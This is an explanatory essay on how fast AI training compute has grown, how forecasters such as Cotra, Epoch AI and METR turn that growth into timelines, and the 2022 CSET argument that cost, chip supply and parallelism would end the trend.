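# Forecasting AI from the growth of training compute, and the case that the growth cannot last

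## How fast training compute has grown

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The count excludes the computation used to run the finished model. Since about 2010, the training compute of leading models has grown several-fold each year, and forecasters have extended that curve to estimate when very capable AI will arrive. Other researchers have replied that the curve must flatten because money, chips and electricity are limited. Both arguments depend on the yearly growth rate, and a modest difference in that rate compounds into a large difference in training compute after five years.

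Most of the arithmetic in training a language model goes into repeatedly predicting the next word of a text and adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely, over a vast quantity of text. The total depends roughly on the size of the model and the amount of data. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, a New York Times article in Italian translation, puts the training compute of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, at about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over a million times more.

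OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez better known as *AI and Compute*, attributed AI progress to better algorithms, more data and more compute. Forecasters follow compute partly because it is the only one of the three that is easy to count. Another reason is that, as Amodei and Hernandez observed, adding compute had predictably improved performance in many areas of AI, a regularity the industry now calls a scaling law. Bhatia illustrates the improvement with three OpenAI models completing the words "Albert Einstein is known for". GPT-1 produced a rambling phone call between Albert and a woman named Veronica, GPT-2 a biography with the wrong birthplace and the wrong university, and GPT-3.5 a short, accurate summary. The models also differed in design and data, so compute does not explain all of the improvement. Some advances also need relatively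 little compute. The original transformer, introduced in 2017 and the basis of today's language models, used only about 15 times the compute of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, while AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program also from 2017, used 300,000 times as much.

### Estimating what developers do not publish

Few developers publish their total training compute, so researchers estimate it. OpenAI, for example, estimated AlexNet's in two ways, one of which was to count operations. AlexNet's training set held 1.2 million images, the network went through them 90 times, and each pass over an image required 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs. Each pair is two operations, and training roughly triples the work because the computer also has to calculate a correction for every layer after each prediction. Multiplying these numbers gives a little under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

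Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. AlexNet's developers reported training it on two graphics chips (GPUs) for five to six days. Each chip could perform at most 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that they ran at a third of that speed on average. This gives 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost exactly the same as the other method.

Estimates do not always agree so closely. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used both methods in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and expected most of their estimates to be right to within a factor of about two. The assumed chip speed is a weak point. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the data, OpenAI usually assumed a third of the maximum speed and the 2022 team often assumed a tenth, a choice that alone can change an estimate threefold (*Compute trends across three eras of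 machine learning*, 2022).

Some developers now disclose too little for either method. In those cases, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, assuming that a language model probably took about as much compute to train as models with similar scores whose compute is known. This is reasonable for filling gaps in a database, but the estimates can't be used as evidence that compute improves scores, because they are based on that assumption. They will also be too high for developers who train models unusually efficiently.

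All these figures cover only the final training run. Developers run many experiments beforehand, and they rarely report what those used.

### Three growth rates

Sevilla and colleagues collected estimates for 123 "milestone" models published between 1952 and 2022. A model could qualify if it had more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, made a major advance in performance or was used in a notable setting. They chose models from 2020 onwards subjectively, because these were too recent to have gathered citations. They plotted the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and fitted straight lines. Steady exponential growth forms a straight line on such a plot, and the slope gives the doubling time.

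Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months (uncertainty range 17 to 29). That is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. From 2010, training compute doubled about every six months (uncertainty range 4 to 9). Starting the new period in 2012 instead barely changes the result.

Sevilla and colleagues also separated out a group of very large models that begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, the first of DeepMind's Go-playing programs. These took roughly 100 times the compute of other models of their day, and their compute doubled only about every 10 months. This growth rate is shakier because it rests on 16 models, which the team picked by eye before choosing a statistical threshold to match. Other thresholds give much the same slope. A bigger concern is that two AlphaGo versions from 2017 were far larger than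 other models of the time, which makes the trend line start high and climb slowly. Among models that set a new record for compute, growth after 2015 was slower than before with those two systems included and about as fast as before without them.

With a doubling time of *T* months, compute grows by a factor of 2^(12/*T*) in a year and 2^(60/*T*) in five years. The last row below is OpenAI's 2018 result.

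| Models | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone models before 2010 | 20 months | 1.5 times | 8 times |
| Very large models, late 2015 to 2022 | 10 months | 2.3 times | 64 times |
| Other milestone models, 2010 to 2022 | 6 months | 4 times | about 1,000 times |
| 15 well-known systems, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times | about 200,000 times |

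Training compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 200 times as much over five years as compute that doubles every 6 months. To find out why the two estimates differ, Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to OpenAI's period. The 31 models from September 2012 to December 2017 gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. So OpenAI's estimate was about right for its period, and its small sample did not cause the difference.

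The period's end date was a problem because the AlphaGo systems pulled up the end of the line fitted to those years, to about 10²¹ FLOP. The line fitted to the next four years starts twenty times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹, and doubles every 4.5 months. Because of that drop, a single line fitted to the whole decade has a doubling time of 5.7 months, slower than either half. This could be a single trend that slowed after 2017, or two trends that OpenAI had mixed together. Sevilla and colleagues prefer two trends, partly because they think a sudden jump in funding explains the very large models. They also cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, whereas OpenAI's trend implied several hundred times as much.

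Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. In 2018 OpenAI thought the trend might continue for several more years, but warned that past trends could not settle the matter. For the largest models, the trend had already ended. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser still used the 3.4-month figure in 2022 as the basis for their argument that the growth must end.

### The trend since 2020 and the largest known run

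Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of running estimates last updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. "Frontier" here means the five largest models at any time. The 90% interval is 4 to 6 times a year. Over five years, the central estimate compounds to growth of about 3,000 times, with a range from about 1,000 to nearly 8,000 times.

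This population of models differs from the one Sevilla and colleagues studied, so the move from 4 to 5 times a year does not prove that growth accelerated. It is still relevant to their group of very large models, because if compute for the biggest projects had settled into doubling every 10 months, compute for the five largest models could not have kept growing 5 times a year. Sevilla and colleagues had suggested that the slow growth might be noise.

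Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest single training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Bhatia estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took about twice as much, nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI called the run its largest ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs. A chip count without the length of the run or the average speed leaves plenty of room for error, and companies that disclose less may have done larger runs.

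Bhatia's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, if correct, implies slower growth than 5 times a year. It puts Astra's training compute at about 45 times that of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, three and a half years earlier. That is growth of roughly 3 times a year, and if the true figure for Astra is twice as high, the rate is still only 3.6. Two models are too few to establish a trend, as the AlphaGo episode showed, and both are from one company. Still, the comparison is a reason to treat 5 times a year as an average since 2020 and not as the confirmed current rate.

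### When the best model is not the largest

OpenAI's training compute did not rise steadily from GPT-4 to GPT-6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words. Post-training then refines it on narrower tasks, and until recently used about a hundredth as much compute.

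Around September 2024, new post-training techniques emerged for building "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering. These techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. OpenAI applied the techniques to a model smaller than GPT-4.5. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding at the time, and applying the techniques at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken longer and required more experiments.

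Grok 4, by contrast, had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI found the same pattern more widely. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, even as the compute used for the largest models grew fivefold each year. A forecast that infers abilities from the size of the largest training run can therefore predict compute correctly and still be wrong about what the best models can do.

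Epoch AI correctly predicted that the dip in OpenAI's training compute would be temporary. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be so large that multiplying it further would require multiplying total training compute.

They also raised the question of what to count as training compute, which has since become harder to answer. GPT-5 was the smaller project if only the final run counts, but probably the larger one if experiments count too, since OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If a large model generates training data for a small one, part of the compute used to train the large model arguably belongs in the small one's total. Axios reported that OpenAI first gave other models a significant role in supervising training with GPT-6 Astra, and there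 is no agreed rule for counting their share.

### Spending and price-performance

Whatever the exact rate, the growth has two sources. A developer's training compute is the money it spends on the run multiplied by the computation that each dollar buys, which economists of computing call price-performance. Growth rates multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

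Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and that the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these imply that training compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the measured 5. This check is rough because the compute figure starts in 2020 and the chip figure in 2023. Performance per dollar also rose unevenly, hardly changing until mid-2024 and then about doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

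Developers spend money on longer training runs as well as more chips. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

Rising spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth. It multiplies compute by 3.5 a year, or about 1.8 doublings, while better chips multiply it by 1.49, or about 0.6 doublings. If training budgets stopped rising and chips kept improving at the present rate, compute would double about every 20 months, the same pace as before 2010.

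## How forecasters turn compute growth into dates

To get a date from the growth of training compute, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much compute would be enough. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed basing that estimate on biology. She was forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knew how to build it, but evolution and human learning had already produced general intelligence, and researchers can roughly estimate how much computation that took. Cotra called her six estimates "biological anchors". The lowest corresponds to the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, and the highest to that of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Most of the others estimate how much training an artificial network comparable to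 a brain would need.

Cotra then estimated how much compute a developer could afford in each future year. The estimate depended on the price of computation, developers' willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress, or improvements in method that give the same performance with less compute. The forecast date is when the affordable amount passes the required amount.

The anchors are very uncertain, but errors in them shift the forecast date less when compute grows quickly. If the true requirement is ten times higher than the estimate, the date moves 20 months later when compute doubles every six months, and five and a half years later when it doubles every 20 months.

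### A projection with a built-in slowdown

In *Projecting compute trends* (2022), Epoch AI kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required but replaced her estimate of supply with the measured growth in training compute. The team expected growth to slow from a doubling every six months to one about every 20 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law, because spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. They called the time of this change the "reversion date" and estimated it by updating a 2018 calculation by the researcher Ryan Carey. This gave three scenarios, which they weighted by judgment.

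| Scenario | Time for the cost of computation to fall tenfold | Fast growth continues for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 0.75 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 12 years | 0.20 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 0.05 |

The growth rate in year *t* is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates:

growth rate = (fast rate)^*w* × (slow rate)^(1 − *w*)

*w* = exp(−(*t* − 2022)² / (2(*R* − 2022)²))

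Here *R* is the reversion date. The weight *w* is 1 in 2022, so growth starts at the fast rate, and *w* then falls towards 0. Epoch AI describes *w* as one half on the reversion date, but the printed formula gives e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. If the reversion date is 2030, *w* reaches one half in 2031. If the simulations used the printed formula, fast growth lasts slightly longer in them than Epoch AI's description implies.

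Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths, varying the growth rates and the reversion date, and recorded when compute passed each anchor.

| Anchor | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | August 2030 | January 2029 to May 2038 |
| Median, about 10^34.4 FLOP | August 2046 | June 2039 to July 2060 |
| Highest | May 2072 | January 2057 to June 2089 |

These dates depend heavily on how long the fast growth lasts. The central projection for 2025 was 10^25.9 FLOP, about 28 doublings short of the median anchor. Compute would pass that anchor in about 2039 if it doubled every six months, but not until about 2072 if it doubled every 20 months.

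Even the slow phase of the projection may be too fast. In the central projection, compute still doubles about every 14 months between 2070 and 2080. Epoch AI also warned that Moore's law might break down, in which case compute would eventually take much longer than 20 months to double. Partly for this reason, the team described its results as projections of past trends, not predictions.

Epoch AI left out algorithmic progress, which would bring the dates forward. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better methods make a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. If that rate held from 2025 and applied to transformative AI, effective compute would pass the median anchor around 2033 instead of 2046. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found a slower rate in small experiments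 that combined public model designs and datasets from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.9 a year, which would put the date around 2036.

So far, compute has grown faster than Epoch AI projected. Its upper bound for the largest model of 2025 was 10^26.1 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run that year, used about 10^26.7 FLOP, more than three times the upper bound and six times the central projection. At the projected growth rate, that put it nearly a year and a half ahead of the central projection. If GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, was the largest run of 2026, compute that year was only about three times the central projection. Neither comparison tests the reversion date, which even the bearish scenario puts around 2030.

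### From compute to the length of tasks

Nobody can check Cotra's anchors until transformative AI arrives. A newer method forecasts the length of task that an AI can complete, which researchers already measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then fits a curve relating task length to an AI's chance of success. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

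GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That is how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish much faster. The figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do half of all two-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and less clearly defined goals. The people METR tests also lack the background knowledge of someone already on the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours.

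From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by *A*, a measure of how good the algorithms are:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

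The constant λ determines how much extra experimental compute helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. This rate can stay constant only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ, so *A* ends up growing at λ/β times the rate of *E*. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute, then:

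growth in *Y* = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth in total research compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute, *A* × *C*, rises by 1%. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model ε must have been constant. If it stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

Suppose research compute has been doubling every six months and slows to doubling every 12. Its growth rate has halved, so the horizon's growth rate also halves, and the horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to 14. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month of 167 hours requires about 7.4 doublings, which would take 4.3 years at the old pace and 8.6 years at the new one.

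Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether ε is constant. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. If ε is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log compute should show straight lines with the same slope for both families. After allowing for different starting levels, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because all the Llama models had the same amount of training data. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9%. The evidence is limited because it covers two families and the team inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

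One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then first complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the old trend implies. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years rather than four. It is longer because AI reaches 80% reliability later than 50% on tasks of the same length, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

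Progress has since been much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update. It adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The older set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

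A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week. At the current pace, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month with 50% reliability by spring 2027. Even if the doubling time immediately lengthened to 14 months, AI would reach that point in early 2029, so a forecast of 2033 now looks far too late.

Errors in METR's measurements are unlikely to be large enough to make the 2033 date plausible. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that moves a date by only about four months. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort the doubling time, but this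 has not been tested.

The fast trend also applies mainly to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgment, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### When progress outruns compute

The faster doubling is a problem for the proportional rule. A doubling time of seven months means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and one of 3.6 months means about 10 times a year, so the growth rate has roughly doubled on a logarithmic scale. If compute alone explained this, research compute that had been growing fourfold a year would now have to grow 16-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown an average of fivefold a year since 2020 shows no sign of such a jump, although it does not cover compute used for experiments.

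Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including METR's time horizon. Reasoning models are one likely cause. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A new training technique can therefore change how much progress a given amount of compute yields. Whitfill and colleagues do not allow for this because they hold ε constant.

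AI could also speed up AI research. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately excluded a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. Their main model assumes that experimental compute limits research, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. In an appendix, they add research labour to the model and find that the proportional rule still holds if labour and compute grow at similar rates. However, the number of automated researchers could grow much faster than the number of chips.

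In November 2026, a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this by helping with research. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. The argument is plausible, but similar speed-ups can have different causes, and the data on individual companies are sparse.

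### The 2026 drop in pretraining loss

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before post-training. The model gives a probability to each correct token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

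In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain analyzed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year and then by 17% a year.

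Steady growth in compute would not normally produce such a bend, because under standard scaling laws each doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. But OpenAI's chart does not show how much compute each model used, and Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, outsiders can't separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

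The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, the loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, depending on how METR fits the trend. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

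Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. METR researchers suggest that this is because capability also depends on how well a model uses a long output, for example to reason through a problem, which pretraining loss does not measure. OpenAI's models could have improved steadily on benchmarks while the source of the gains shifted from one ability to the other. Techkoll reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis. It would explain why the measures disagree, but not why the loss began to fall so quickly.

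In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) explains the fall itself by suggesting that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the delayed research and unused compute all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as bringing together two years of research. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which left time for a large training run of three to four months, and perhaps for several overlapping ones. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. The loss data fit this explanation well, since, as Mowshowitz observes, OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

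The cause of the rapid fall in loss matters more to forecasters than its exact slope. If OpenAI is catching up, the rapid fall should end once it has used up the backlog, and further progress will again depend on how fast compute grows. If AI-assisted research is the cause, the loss could keep falling quickly even if compute growth slows.

Anthropic's data give some support to the catch-up explanation. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve on December 4, 2026 (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of the difference to the years before, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic would therefore have had less catching up to do. But if its loss really did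 fall faster in 2026, a backlog at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation.

Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because the companies used different test data and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token without making the model any better.

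Kaplan also argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning, the post-training method behind reasoning models, brought large gains on the ECI while hardly changing the loss. A forecaster who tracked only the loss of OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, even though the length of the tasks those models could complete was growing exponentially.

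## The 2022 argument that cost and chip supply would end the trend

Spending on AI cannot outgrow the economy for long, so a trend that depends on rising spending has to end. Two months after OpenAI estimated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, Carey (2018) worked out how long the trend could last in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. At about that rate, the largest experiment needs ten times as much compute every year. The price of computation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

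Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, which probably cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. He put the spending limit for companies at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year, and the limit for the US government at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it once spent on the Manhattan Project. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five or six. Carey's formula for combining the two rates is slightly off, and correcting it makes these dates three to six months earlier. If specialized chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. It could continue for much more than a decade only if the economy grew tenfold a year.

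These were upper limits, and Carey noted that the trend could stop sooner. OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more confident, having told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing hardware.

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's discovery could be a reason to expect less from AI. If compute had been growing faster than people realized, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would also end sooner. Garfinkel compared this to drug development, where people worry when research spending rises sharply but the number of new drugs does not.

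The best-known version of the argument came in January 2022 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In *AI and Compute*, which takes its title from OpenAI's analysis, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated the money, chips and engineering needed to sustain the trend OpenAI had described. They concluded that the trend could last a few more years at most and might already be slowing.

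### The cost of staying on the trend

Lohn and Musser counted compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Google's TPU v3, an AI chip that customers could rent, needed about 57 hours to do that much at its advertised top speed, and renting it for that long cost about $450. GPT-3 took roughly 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, so it would have cost about $1.65 million. They deliberately kept this estimate low. Training rarely exceeds 30 to 50% of a chip's top speed, and they thought $4.6 million was more accurate.

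By the end of 2021, the 3.4-month doubling trend implied a model trained with just over a million petaFLOPS-days of compute, at a cost of more than $450 million. At constant prices, the cost would pass the $3.5 billion price of the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory, in October 2022, the $13.25 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson in May 2023, and US GDP in June 2026. Lohn and Musser thought even a budget as large as the Higgs search's was improbable for a single model, so they expected the trend to break within two or three years.

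They also used the Apollo program as a benchmark, putting its cost at 2.2% of GDP a year, or about $450 billion today. That looks about four times too high. Carey gives NASA's budget in 1966, when its spending peaked, as $4.5 billion and GDP as $815 billion, a share of 0.55%. But the trend is so steep that a fourfold error changes the date when training costs would reach the benchmark by only seven months.

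Cheaper chips make almost as little difference. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every four years, the cost of the largest model reaches US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubles every two years, the date is May 2027. In four years the trend doubles compute 14 times, and better chips offset only one or two of those doublings. Lohn and Musser doubted that chips would improve even that fast. Cloud prices had been flat for years, and Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, offered only 5% more standard-precision arithmetic per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Nvidia had made training two to three times faster by using less precise numbers, but Lohn and Musser expected the gains from that method to run out soon.

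### Counting the world's chips

A developer with unlimited money would still need enough chips. Lohn and Musser estimated the supply from sales figures. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021, and at that rate Nvidia's 15% share came to about 75 million a year. Data centers provided 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so they assumed that 37% of its chips, about 28 million a year, went to data centers. Nvidia had 80% of the market for data-center AI chips, so they put the total supply from all manufacturers at about 35 million a year.

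They assumed that a chip lasts three years and runs at 163 × 10¹² operations a second, a speed that engineers had measured on A100s. Three years of production, all working for three years (about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds), gives:

35 million × 3 × 163 × 10¹² × 9.5 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP

The trend reaches this figure in December 2025. Training one model by then would take every accelerator in every data center for three years, so its developer would have had to start at the end of 2022.

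The weak step is estimating the number of chips from revenue. Data-center chips cost far more than gaming chips, so their 37% share of revenue represents far fewer than 37% of the units. Lohn and Musser acknowledged this and calculated that even a tenfold error in the supply estimate would move the date by only a year.

According to Data Center Dynamics, the research firm TechInsights counted 3.76 million Nvidia data-center GPUs in 2023, 42% more than in 2022. That implies about 2.6 million in 2022, less than a tenth of the 28 million that Lohn and Musser had assumed. CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* reports another 2 million chips from Google and half a million from other companies for 2023.

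Faster chips then made up much of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100, so the stock equals about 45 million A100s. Lohn and Musser had assumed 105 million. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it grows enough to cover that gap in about four months, so their conclusion about the 3.4-month trend stands.

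Chip supply can also grow in response to demand. In a 2019 comment on *On AI and Compute*, a forum post about Carey and Garfinkel, a reader argued that manufacturers will build more factories if buyers will pay enough for huge numbers of processors. No building program could keep up with compute that grows 11.5-fold a year, but a calculation that holds chip production constant is much weaker evidence that slower growth will end.

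### One model on thousands of chips

Lohn and Musser thought developers might struggle to get enough chips working together on one model well before they ran out of money or chips. Using a scaling law that OpenAI had published in 2020, they estimated the compute needed to train two hypothetical models. One, which they called GPT-4, had 17.5 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), 100 times as many as GPT-3. Training it would take 7,600 GPUs running for a year and cost about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would take 83,000 GPUs running for a year and cost over $2 billion. A government could afford that, and the GPUs would make up only 0.2% of their estimate of yearly chip supply.

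Splitting training across many chips is fairly simple when the model fits on one chip. Each chip holds a full copy, trains it on a different slice of the data and regularly combines its corrections with those from the other chips. The largest models no longer fit, so developers put different layers of the network on different chips and also divide single layers among several chips. A chip that holds a late layer must wait for results from the earlier ones, and chips that share a layer must exchange partial results before any of them can continue. As the number of chips grows, they can spend a larger share of their time sending data and waiting instead of calculating.

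Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 language model with 530 billion parameters, used 4,480 GPUs. Each copy of the model occupied 280 of them, with its layers spread over 35 servers and each layer divided among the eight GPUs in a server. Several copies trained at once on different data. Lohn and Musser give the number of copies as eight, but 4,480 GPUs are enough for 16. They called managing the traffic among the GPUs arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and noted that some experts doubted whether developers could split transformers much further.

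Of the three limits, the one on splitting training runs across more chips has held up worst, because developers did split them much further. xAI's Colossus supercomputer had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That is 45 times as many as Megatron-Turing used. Colossus may never have used all its chips to train one model, but OpenAI says it used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra.

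### Algorithms and talent

Lohn and Musser expected progress to continue, but to depend more on better algorithms and hardware than on ever larger budgets. They did not expect efficiency gains to make up fully for slower growth in compute. From 2012 to 2018, the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell by a factor of 25, while the compute used for the largest models grew 300,000-fold.

They saw more promise in tailoring methods to particular problems. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only a few weeks to train on 16 TPUs and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. They also expected companies to train fewer giant models and spend more effort adapting them, as OpenAI had done when it turned GPT-3 into Codex, a program that writes code.

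Lohn and Musser therefore advised policymakers that the United States should compete for researchers more than for computing power, by investing in computer science education and granting more visas to AI specialists. They said a planned national program to provide academics with computing power should also train them to design efficient algorithms and run large systems. They also worried that a few rich organizations would control the largest models, so they wanted governments to encourage these organizations to give vetted outsiders access, with safeguards against misuse.

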